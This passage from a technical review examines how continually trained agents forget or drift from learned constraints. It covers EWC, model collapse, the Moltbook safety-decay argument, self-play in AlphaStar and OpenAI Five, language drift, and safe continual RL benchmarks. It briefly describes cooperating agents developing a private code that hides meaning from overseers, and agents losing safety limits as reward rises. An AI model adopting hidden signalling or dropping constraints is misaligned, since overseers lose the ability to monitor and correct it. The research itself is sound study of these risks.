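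The diagonal omits that relationship. Its entry for each weight is ½, so EWC reduces to the uniform penalty that did badly above. With λ = 1, the refusal ends at 0.57 and the new output at 0.27. Raising λ to 20 keeps the refusal at 0.94 but leaves the new output at 0.73, so the agent has barely learned the new task. No value of λ lets the agent both keep the refusal and learn the new task, although the full matrix still would.

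The diagonal can also underestimate the rise in the old loss. If a constraint depends equally on a thousand weights and all of them shift by the same amount, the true rise is a thousand times what the diagonal predicts. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes an intermediate solution for image-generating models, a matrix built from one direction in weight space. This matrix would be exact in the rotated example, where a single input defines the constraint.

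Even the full matrix describes the old loss only near θ*, so it can underestimate the damage when new training weakens a constraint that an agent has learned well. For example, the reference policy of the purchasing agent refuses to reveal its price 99% of the time. If a single weight sets the log-odds of refusing, its Fisher value is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an agent that refuses half the time. The penalty for changing that weight is therefore weaker when the agent is more confident. If new training lowers the refusal rate to 50%, the quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.105 from the reference policy, but the actual figure is 0.637.

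Results also depend on how programmers compute the Fisher values. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five methods on an image-recognition test split into five successive tasks. Average final accuracy was 84.9% with exact values, 83.4% with a common shortcut that squares the summed gradient of a whole batch, and 69.5% without EWC. On an easier test, all the methods did equally well at their best settings, but the shortcut needed a λ several orders of magnitude larger. A company that copied λ from someone else's code could therefore leave its constraints almost unprotected.

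### Forgetting and true conflict

Both tasks in the example have a common solution, so losing the constraint was forgetting in the strict sense. Now suppose the new data reward the agent for revealing its reserve price, because deals then close faster. The new task has the same input as the constraint, (1, 0), but a target of 0, so no weights can satisfy both. Training on the two together gives an output of 0.5, and EWC gives λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.9 for λ = 9. Choosing λ here means choosing how much to value secrecy relative to quick deals, and the company would still have to make that choice if the agent had better memory.

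The sign of the gradients does not distinguish the two cases, because the gradients oppose each other in both. One can train a copy of the agent on both sets of data and see whether it fits them, but a failure may only mean that the training was too short or the network too small. For example, a network with two weights cannot generally satisfy three unrelated tasks.

Between easy coexistence and outright conflict there is a continuous range. It depends on the angle between the two inputs, which is about 37 degrees in the original example:

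| Angle between inputs | Refusal after training on the new task alone | Second weight needed to satisfy both |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.75 | −0.58 |
| 37° | 0.36 | −1.33 |
| 10° | 0.03 | −5.67 |
| 0° | 0 | none exists |

At 10 degrees a common solution exists, but it is so far from the starting weights that a short run of fine-tuning might not reach it. Evron and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the size of the common solution. Similar inputs must then have similar targets, and the worst possible forgetting after one pass through two tasks occurs at 45 degrees. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect large networks to have a common solution near the old weights, because many settings of the weights perform equally well. That is plausible for secrecy and delivery dates, but spare capacity doesn't help when the company rewards an action it also forbids. The formulation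 by Coursey and colleagues requires one policy to meet all old and new cost limits, so no policy qualifies if those limits conflict.

### Must isolated agents lose their safety training?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical claim about forgetting. It argues that a society of agents that train on one another's output can't have continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human correction, and unchanging safety all at once. The paper represents safety as an ideal distribution π* over everything an agent might write. In each round, the agents generate N samples, possibly discard some by a rule of their own, and then adjust their weights to make the remaining samples as probable as possible. The paper measures lost safety as the KL divergence of π* from the distribution the agents sample from.

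Let Θₜ be the weights of all the agents in round t. The isolation condition is

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ)

Once we know the current weights, in other words, the human standard has no further influence on the next ones. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No processing of the weights can add information about π* that they did not already contain.

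The inequality allows this information to stay constant, so it does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the information inevitably decays. Agents that copied their weights from one round to the next would satisfy the isolation condition and lose nothing. Mutual information is also a poor measure of safety. An agent that revealed its price exactly when it should refuse would contain as much information about the rule as one that obeyed it. If π* is a single fixed distribution, there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, so both sides of the inequality are zero. The inequality is informative only if the human standard is treated as unknown and drawn from a range of possible standards.

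The argument for an actual loss therefore rests on sampling. If the agents produce a behaviour with probability p, the chance that N samples contain no instance of it is (1 − p)ᴺ. With 1,000 samples per round, a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred samples is almost certain to appear, but one that occurs once in a thousand is missing from about 37% of rounds. A refusal that is needed only for a rare question could easily be missing from the samples.

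A behaviour does not weaken merely because a training round omits it. In the two-weight network, training on an input perpendicular to the constraint input would leave the refusal at 1 forever. Wang and colleagues assume that omitted behaviours decay, without deriving this from how networks learn, and call the assumption locality of maintenance. If the samples contain neither a behaviour nor anything close to it, its expected probability after the update is at most (1 − η) times the old one plus a remainder, where η is now a constant between 0 and 1. Gradient interference could cause this decay, but the size of η would depend on how much the tasks overlap. If the remainder stayed at 0.0005 with η at 0.1, the upper limit on the probability would level off at 0.005 rather than zero.

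The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. When the behaviour appears, the samples may over-represent it. In the simplest case, each new probability equals the share of the last round's samples that show the behaviour. A behaviour with probability 0.001 then drops to zero in 37% of rounds and rises to about 0.0016 on average in the others, so its expected probability is still 0.001. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves that this kind of training preserves the average while making the samples noisier.

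Repeated sampling destroys variety, because a behaviour whose probability reaches zero can't return. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that with two possible outputs, the probability of each always ends at 0 or 1. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the process to genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene takes over a finite population by chance. If an agent reveals its price 1% of the time, the average probability stays at 1%, so the agent has a 99% chance of ending up never revealing the price and a 1% chance of always revealing it. With a thousand independent constraints of this kind, about ten would end up always being violated and the rest never. The overall rate of violations would be the same as before, but anyone who found one of the ten could exploit it every time.

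The divergence that Wang and colleagues use to measure lost safety grows when agents turn to unsafe responses, but also when they concentrate on a few safe ones. An agent that dropped one of two equally good ways of refusing would score worse, even though it still obeyed its constraint.

A push towards unsafe behaviour has to come from something else, such as the rule by which the agents select their samples. Suppose the rule is twice as likely to keep a negotiation if an agent revealed the price in it, because those negotiations closed quickly, and that there are enough samples to ignore chance. The odds of revealing the price then double every round, and the rate goes from 1% to 56% in seven rounds. A rule with the opposite preference also satisfies the isolation condition, but it would bring the rate below 0.01% in the same time.

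Wang and colleagues also present evidence that safety declined in two small closed systems, but this can't establish that safety must decline in every such system. Their main case study, the agent forum Moltbook, was not isolated from human influence. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that an exposed backend let humans post as any agent, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how human-written configuration files set the agents' beliefs and posting rules.

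### What outside data changes

Human corrections violate the isolation condition, so information about π* can increase again. A company provides such information when it reviews its agent's negotiations and adds examples of correct refusals. Sellers' messages also come from outside, but they help only if they contain evidence about what the company forbids, and a month of deals in which nobody asks for the reserve price contains almost none.

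Keeping old data may be enough to limit the damage, even without new corrections. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that models degrade when each generation's output replaces the previous data, but not when it accumulates alongside the original. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes the result for linear regression, where the excess error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times that of the first generation. If the batches are equal in size, the k-th generation adds error proportional to 1/k², because its data are a shrinking share of the total, and these terms sum to π²/6. If each batch replaced the last, every generation would add the same amount of error, and after 100 generations the excess error would be about 100 times that of the first.

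*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The apparent conflict with the π²/6 result comes from their different standards. *Strong Model Collapse* compares the mixture's performance with that of the same amount of real data, while the π²/6 result concerns whether the error stays bounded over many generations. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the bounded-error finding to a wider class of models under standard assumptions, even as the real share approaches zero. It also constructs cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse is arbitrarily fast. All of these results concern overall error, which could stay bounded even if a model lost one rarely tested constraint.

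An agent can keep a record of its original constraints in another form. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) identifies the parts of a language model responsible for refusals before self-training begins, then penalises any change in them. Safety scores stayed above 95% in runs of up to 5,000 steps. The method needs no human correction after the start, so if we count the stored record as part of the system's state, the isolation condition still holds and the original information survives. However, it departs from the update rule of Wang and colleagues, in which agents learn only from their latest samples. The results weaken the case that isolation alone makes the loss of safety inevitable, though high benchmark scores don't prove that safety will last indefinitely.

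Two later surveys draw narrower conclusions than Wang and colleagues. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats their result as "a design constraint rather than a universal empirical law" and calls for tests in which agents learn from harmless data while researchers check them with fixed safety questions. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) regards it as an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve a safety property.

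## Experiments with agents trained against or alongside one another

In the mathematical models, co-adaptation and forgetting are separate causes of drift. When two agents train together, the causes combine, because each agent's behaviour is the other's training data. If a seller's agent stops bluffing, the buyer's agent no longer practises against bluffs, and further training can erase its response to bluffing. Many experiments on this use games, where researchers can save every version of an agent and later play old versions against new ones.

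### Self-play that forgets old opponents

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trained agents on ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, with a memory of the last three rounds. For naive self-play, in which the opponent is always a copy of the agent's latest version, they saved the policy after each of 100 updates and played the saved versions against one another. Each version tended to beat the one just before it, but over the whole run the versions alternated between winning and losing against earlier and later ones, which showed that the agent was cycling, as in the disc game.

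The researchers also varied which earlier versions the agent trained against. When they drew opponents from its whole history, each version beat most of its predecessors. When they drew only from the more recent half, the agent tended to beat those versions but lose to the ones just outside that range. For example, version 80 would typically beat version 60 and lose to version 39. Drawing from the whole history but strongly favouring recent versions produced cycles again.

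Losing to an old version can be a sign of forgetting here because each match lasts ten rounds, so an agent can react to its opponent's recent moves and one policy can beat many different opponents. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, no policy can beat every opponent, so such a loss wouldn't indicate forgetting. The success of whole-history training suggests that the network could represent a policy that beats many opponents, and that the narrower training failed to keep it. The win rates come from one run of each method, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative. Each pairing had only 30 matches, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the overall pattern is more reliable than any one result.

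A much larger experiment points the same way. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar, an agent that DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. They compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of their training, with one map and one type of army. They rated each agent's strength against a fixed set of test agents. As a proxy for forgetting, they took its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training:

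| Training opponents | Strength (Elo rating) | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The first and last agents differ by 21 points, which under the paper's rating formula gives the stronger one about a 51% chance of winning a game. A developer who looked only at strength would call them equal, although the first agent lost more often than not to at least one earlier version of itself. Training only against past versions prevented this but produced much weaker agents. The mixture did well both in strength and against earlier versions.

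Because only the choice of opponents differed, this comparison is good evidence that partners cause changes in what an agent retains.

### Choosing which old opponents to replay

Playing every past version equally often wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. For this reason Vinyals and colleagues introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses a stored opponent B for the learning agent A with probability

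P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

The sum runs over all stored opponents C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that A seldom beats, and does so more strongly as p increases. An alternative for when the hardest opponents are too strong to learn from is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents at about A's level.

Suppose a company trains its purchasing agent against three stored versions of a seller's agent, and the buyer beats them 95%, 60% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, the three sellers receive about 0.3%, 20% and 80% of the practice negotiations. If the buyer then forgets how to handle the first seller and its success rate there falls to 50%, the method raises that seller's share to about 24%, so the buyer gets more practice at what it has forgotten.

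This works only if the win rates are up to date. If the company kept using the old figure of 95%, the first seller would appear in only about one practice negotiation in 300. An opponent with a recorded win rate of 100% would never appear, so that rate could never change through practice. Vinyals and colleagues avoided this by running separate evaluation matches throughout training. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, does the same for a limited store of past versions. It also resets the estimated win rate to 50% whenever a new version takes over a slot.

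*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five, an agent for the team game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. This mix was meant to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

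Each of the N stored versions had a score qᵢ, and the system chose version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to exp(qᵢ). When the current agent beat version i, the score changed by

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

with η = 0.01. When the current agent lost, the score stayed the same. Since the agent meets version i in a share pᵢ of its games against past versions, pᵢ cancels out of the average. The score falls by η/N times the agent's win rate against that version, however rarely they meet.

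Scores never rise under this rule, but a forgotten opponent can still become more likely to be selected if its score falls more slowly than the others. If the agent wins 90% of its games against most of 100 stored versions but only 40% against one of them, that one's odds of selection relative to each of the others grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) after about 20,000 games against past versions. That may be fast enough for a system that plays thousands of games at once, but it would be far too slow for a company that closes a few hundred deals a month.

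OpenAI Five beat the world champions in 2019, but its success doesn't show that it needed to play 20% of its training games against past versions of itself. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they settled many details, including some large ones, without full comparisons. *Syllabus* (2024) compared naive self-play with equal and prioritised sampling of past opponents in the game LaserTag and found no difference. But it measured win rates against an agent that moved at random, and an agent could forget a great deal about skilled opponents and still do as well against a random one. The experiment also saved a new opponent only every 800 updates in a run of 4,000, so there were few past opponents to sample, and the paper suggests that longer training might be needed.

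Replaying the agent's own past also can't supply tactics that the agent never encountered. AlphaStar's full training therefore used a league, a growing collection of frozen agents that several learners added to. The main agents, which were the ones DeepMind wanted to improve, played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past members of the league. The remaining 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses.

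Main exploiters trained against the current main agents, while league exploiters trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Exploiters did not have to play well in general. The system reset main exploiters to an imitation of human play each time it added them to the league. In the simplified comparison, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the paper's formula, an agent rated 1,824 would beat one rated 1,540 about 67% of the time.

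The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved agents. Vinyals and colleagues found that the best mixture of these agents at any time consisted mostly of recent ones, which suggests little cycling. They also tested the main agents against 17 agents outside the league that were trained to follow particular strategies. The main agents beat a growing share of them as training went on.

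### Turning human language into a private code

Agents with a common goal can drift too. Suppose a company trains its purchasing agent with a simulated seller and rewards both for quick deals. The pair might come to use "we value flexibility" as a signal that the reserve price is above $90, and both would score well.

Researchers call this kind of change language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three forms found in earlier experiments. In structural drift, the agents drop grammar they don't need, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when "an old teaching" came to mean an old man. In functional drift, words no longer match actions, as when an agent agrees to one trade and carries out another. Functional drift would be the most serious for a company that relies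 on written deals.

Lu and colleagues first studied drift in a toy game with an artificial vocabulary, in which every word had one correct meaning. A sender saw an object with five properties and described it in five words, and a receiver tried to reconstruct the object. Both had learned the vocabulary imperfectly beforehand, scoring about 65%. Joint training raised the receiver's accuracy on properties above the sender's accuracy on words, so the receiver was reconstructing some properties correctly from the wrong words. In one case, a neighbouring word gradually replaced the correct one.

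The main experiment used natural language. A sender translated French into English, and a receiver translated that English into German. The agents first learned separately from human translations. They then trained together on captions from a collection of 30,000 images, with a reward that depended only on the German, so the sender's messages did not have to remain English.

The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations in which higher is better. They also gave the English caption to a separate program that had to pick the matching image out of 20, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The table gives averages over five runs, taken at the point in training where the German was best:

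| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Correct image chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Receiver learns, sender frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Both learn from the task alone | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Both learn, with a limit on message length | 26.9 | 23.4 | 18.9% |
| Both learn, with human translations replayed (weight 1) | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Both learn, with human translations replayed (weight 5) | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
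| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

When both agents learned from the task alone, the German score rose by more than 11 points while the English score halved. (The paper's text gives a smaller English fall of 10.2 points.) For a picture of a baby smiling at another child, the sender wrote "a nice baby smiles of another child" followed by a row of full stops. It sometimes invented words, such as "acacgame". A company that monitored only the German would have seen steady improvement.

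Freezing the sender prevented the drift but left the German score about five points lower. A frozen sender learns nothing, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of a changing partner from the effect of the reward. A sender trained with a frozen receiver might also drift, towards whatever wording that receiver handled best.

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) trained negotiating agents on 5,808 human dialogues in which two people divided items such as books, hats and balls, then improved them by having them bargain with each other. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) describes the learner as bargaining with a fixed copy of itself. A fixed partner can't adapt to the learner, but the learner can still adopt odd language that happens to work on that partner. The 2017 experiment alternated the reward-based updates with further training on the human dialogues to keep the agents from diverging from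 human language.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues let a temporary copy of the agents drift, then passed on part of what it had learned. They call the lasting pair of agents the students and the temporary pair the teachers. Each round in the translation experiment has four steps:

1. Copy the student sender and receiver to make a teacher sender and receiver.
2. Train the two teachers together on the translation task for 4,000 steps. They get better at the task, and their English starts to drift.
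3. Have the teacher sender translate French sentences into English, choosing the likeliest word each time. Train the student sender for 200 steps to imitate these translations.
4. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver for 300 steps to turn its English into good German. Then begin the next round with the updated students.

The student sender learns only from the teacher's English, not from the task reward. Because the period of imitation is short, the student tends to pick up regular patterns, which are easier to learn than oddities. As this explanation predicts, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's in most rounds. A test in the toy game also supports the explanation. Longer imitation damaged the language when the student imitated the teacher's full word probabilities, which carry more detail than its chosen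 words.

The method limits drift only while it is running. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply each time while the German score kept improving. Applying such a remedy once before release therefore wouldn't prevent drift in an agent that kept learning freely afterwards.

Replaying human translations (the fifth and sixth rows of the table) is simpler and scores nearly as well. At every step, the agents minimise the task loss plus the loss on the human translations, weighted by α. But Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found that this protection fails late in training. After about 150,000 steps, the English score collapsed suddenly and reproducibly. A larger α delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and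 it lowered the German score. The table can't show this late failure because it gives each method's scores from the point in training when it did best on the task.

The probable cause is gradient interference. The gradients of the two losses were roughly perpendicular early in training, but at the point of collapse they began to oppose each other. The human translations came from a general collection, while the task used image captions. Lu and colleagues suspect that this mismatch created the conflict, though they say the exact mechanism is unclear. The purchasing agent might face a similar conflict if its stored examples of refusals don't resemble the negotiations it currently handles.

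The supervised variant of seeded iterated learning adds the human translations to the teachers' training in step 2 and leaves the student's imitation unchanged, so the conflicting losses affect only the temporary copies. This variant avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score of the methods compared and a German score about as good as the others. It also assigned higher probability to real human translations than the original method did, though lower than plain replay did. Mixing human translations directly into the student's training data worked less well, and the results depended heavily on the proportions.

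### Anchoring an agent to human behaviour

Another way to limit drift is to penalise the KL divergence between the current policy P and a reference Q that represents human behaviour. The order of the two matters here as well:

KL(Q ‖ P) = −H(Q) − E_Q[ln P]

KL(P ‖ Q) = −H(P) − E_P[ln Q]

H is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is, and E is an average over samples from the distribution in its subscript. In the first line, H(Q) doesn't depend on the agent, so if Q is the distribution of human text, lowering the first divergence means making human text more probable under the agent, which is what replay does. Lowering the second divergence rewards the agent for writing text that is probable under the reference, but also for varying its output.

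In the translation experiment, Lu and colleagues tried the second form, with a language model trained on image captions as the reference. It did worse than training on the task alone, in both German and English. They attribute this to the reward for variety. Without that reward, the method did better than task training alone but still allowed more drift than seeded iterated learning. The choice of reference may also have contributed, because a caption model without access to the French text can measure how fluent the English is but not whether the translation is correct.

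AlphaStar used a more successful anchor, a network trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Training penalised the agent when its action probabilities moved away from that network's. In the simplified setting, the imitation network alone had a rating of 936. Reinforcement learning starting from that network reached 1,020, and adding the penalty raised this to 1,400. Without any human data, the rating was 149. Staying near human play therefore helped the agent learn, but the ratings measure only playing strength, not how human its play remained.

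### Human partners and slower updates

Few of these experiments tested the agents with people, and those that did mostly measured skill. Vinyals and colleagues entered three saved versions of AlphaStar in the game's online matchmaking system under anonymous accounts. The final version ranked above 99.8% of ranked players. They chose these conditions so that opponents would stay roughly the same during the test, and they note that the test doesn't directly measure how well people could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. They had to stop testing the midpoint version after 50 games because it was no longer anonymous.

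Berner and colleagues opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to look for exploitable weaknesses. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, winning 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Repeat winners may have found a weakness they could reuse, or they may have been good teams that played often.

To assess language drift, Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare English translations. When shown the French sentence as well, the judges preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from task training alone in 88% of comparisons between the two. There were too few judgements to tell reliably whether seeded iterated learning differed from replay. The judges read sentences but didn't interact with the agents, so the results don't show whether a person's replies would have corrected the drift.

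Deployed agents may also learn far more slowly than those in these experiments. The rock-paper-scissors agents cycled within 100 updates, and 100 monthly updates would take more than eight years. But a monthly fine-tuning run on thousands of deals can contain many such updates, so elapsed time is a poor predictor of how much a policy will change.

A purchasing agent also deals with many sellers at once, and their variety offers some of the protection of a mixed pool of opponents. However, these are only current sellers, so once they have all given up a tactic, the agent stops practicing against it unless the company has kept records of old negotiations to train it on.

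## Experiments with controllers that keep learning under safety limits

When an agent forgets how to answer a bluff, the drop in its reward reveals the problem, but forgetting a safety constraint can raise its reward. For example, a robot rewarded for the distance it covers scores higher if it ignores its speed limit. Experiments on constraints therefore have to measure violations separately from reward.

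Coursey and colleagues combine their requirements for reward, memory and cost in one problem. While the agent trains on task τ, its policy π should solve

maximise V_τ(π)
subject to V_κ(π) ≥ V_κ(π_κ) − ε for every earlier task κ
and C_κ(π) ≤ d_κ for every earlier task κ and for τ

Here V is expected total reward, C is expected total cost, d is the cost limit and π_κ is the best policy the agent found on task κ. The tolerance ε allows some loss of reward on old tasks but no violation of their cost limits. But the agent gathers new data only on τ, so an ordinary learning algorithm has no current measurement of the agent's reward or cost on earlier tasks.

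### Robots that lose and regain limbs

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, trained two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. The robots earned reward mainly for moving forward and incurred a cost of 1 at every time step above a speed limit, about 3.2 metres per second for the cheetah and 2.6 for the ant. Every million steps, the researchers removed or restored limbs, but they never changed the speed limits. Over eight million steps, each robot spent four million intact, two million without its back limbs and two million without its front limbs. The researchers chose such severe damage because a single policy could cope with milder changes, such as a different mass or friction.

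The later study by Coursey and colleagues repeated this with more algorithms. All of them restrict how far one update can move the policy:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from reward alone.
- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) looks for the update that most improves reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.
- PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID put a price on cost and raise it when the agent exceeds the limit.
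- PPO+EWC adds the elastic weight consolidation penalty to PPO.
- Experience replay trains PPO on equal parts old and new experience.
- Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with the reward r replaced by r − 5c, where c is the cost of the current step.
- Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone but divides each old sample's contribution to the Fisher values by 1 + c, so that weights behind costly behaviour can change more easily.

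The table gives averages over five random seeds. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit, divided by the difference between initial and final reward.

| Algorithm | Cheetah reward | Cheetah forgetting | Cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant forgetting | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
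| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

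On the ant, PPO+EWC had a higher cost than plain PPO. The difference is within the variation between seeds, and the order is reversed on the cheetah, so this is weak evidence that EWC makes violations worse, but EWC clearly didn't prevent them. PPO+EWC never learned the speed limit because its reward doesn't include cost. The EWC penalty protected the weights behind the agent's old behaviour of running as fast as possible. CF-EWC makes those weights easier to change, but it also failed because nothing in its reward favours slowing down.

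The fall from 11,062 to 312 with Safe EWC therefore comes mostly from putting cost into the reward, and it's unclear how much EWC's memory adds. The study didn't include the direct test, which would be PPO with the same cost penalty and no EWC. The closest comparisons are PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, which both penalise cost without EWC. They forgot more than Safe EWC on the cheetah but less on the ant.

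Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost penalty to the network's loss instead of to the reward. Every reported number matches the PPO+EWC results, including the standard deviations. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak. It may have had no effect, because the cost of actions already taken is a constant, and adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient.

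CPO kept costs low but lost the most reward through forgetting. On the ant, it also learned faster than the others, so it had more reward to lose. Most of the other algorithms were still learning to move the ant until late in the sequence, and they often did better on returning to a task than when they had left it. In the earlier study by Coursey and colleagues, PPO+EWC's forgetting on the intact ant was −402%, which means it improved greatly between visits. Low forgetting on the ant is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm retains what it has learned.

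Five seeds are also too few for the finer comparisons. With the cheetah's front leg missing, the earlier study reports a cost of 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO. The later one reports 359 and 39, which reverses the order. On the intact cheetah, Safe EWC had the lower cost in both studies. The ant results aren't independent confirmation, because the CPO figures are the same in both papers.

Experience replay had the least forgetting on the cheetah, but its reward was a quarter of PPO's, and its cost was low largely because the robot ran slowly. On the ant and a third benchmark, replay ran out of memory with its buffer of five million past experiences. The low reward may come more from combining replay with PPO than from replay itself, since PPO is designed to learn from data the current policy has just generated. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement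 Learning* (2026) compared PPO with soft actor-critic, an algorithm designed to reuse stored data, on a sequence of simulated parking tasks. PPO forgot old tasks after each switch. Soft actor-critic retained them as long as its buffer held enough old samples, and forgot them as new samples replaced the old ones.

### An arm that must not tip a mug

The third benchmark in the later study by Coursey and colleagues is a simulated robotic arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer. It trains on each task for two million steps, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on the table.

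| Algorithm | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC had little more than a third of CPO's safety cost, but it succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost and almost never completed a task. An arm that seldom reaches its goal may also seldom come near the mug, so a low cost doesn't show that it has remembered the constraint.

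The size of Safe EWC's penalty may be partly to blame. In the earlier study, the researchers set the multiplier to 5 so that cost would matter about as much as reward for robots whose cost was at most 1 per step. The later study kept that multiplier for the arm, where a fallen mug has a cost of 90 per step, so the penalty reaches 450.

When the task changed from the faucet to the button, CPO's violations rose sharply, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They rose again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets the constraint when the reward changes.

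That can't fully explain the first spike, because CPO had never trained on the button task. It had learned to avoid the mug on the way to a faucet, and this apparently didn't carry over to a different movement. CPO's update rule offers no protection against this. It requires

C(π_k) + predicted change in cost ≤ d

where π_k is the current policy and both terms are estimates from its recent experience. The rule contains no limits from earlier tasks, and it can't register a danger in the new task until the arm has started tipping mugs.

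The second spike could come from forgetting or from another failure to carry the constraint over from the faucet task. To find out, one could save the policy at the end of the first button task, then run it and the later policy on the same button episodes. If the saved policy tipped the mug less, CPO would have forgotten some of its earlier training. The study's cost figures can't settle this because they come from agents still in training.

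Safe EWC showed no such spike, but its cost over the whole button task averaged 42,172, about five times CPO's 8,388. Both figures varied widely between seeds. CPO apparently broke the limit abruptly and then corrected itself. That may be acceptable under a soft constraint, but if a purchasing agent must never reveal its reserve price, a brief violation could do as much harm as a long one.

### Behaviour in situations the agent no longer visits

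The robots went back to every task, so any loss of skill eventually lowered their reward. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied behaviour in states that an agent has stopped reaching. They use CLOSE for states near the start of a task and FAR for states the agent can reach only through CLOSE. An agent may have learned to handle FAR in earlier training. While it learns CLOSE, its new data contain nothing from FAR, and gradient interference can damage its behaviour in FAR before it gets there.

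In one experiment, a simulated robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order, in one episode. It could already do the last two tasks. The researchers fine-tuned it on the full sequence and tested it on each task separately during training. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final task had fallen to zero, although it still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. After 500,000 steps, it gave a low probability to the correct actions throughout the test runs. Once the robot began to reach the final task again, it relearned the task slowly and ended up with a different policy.

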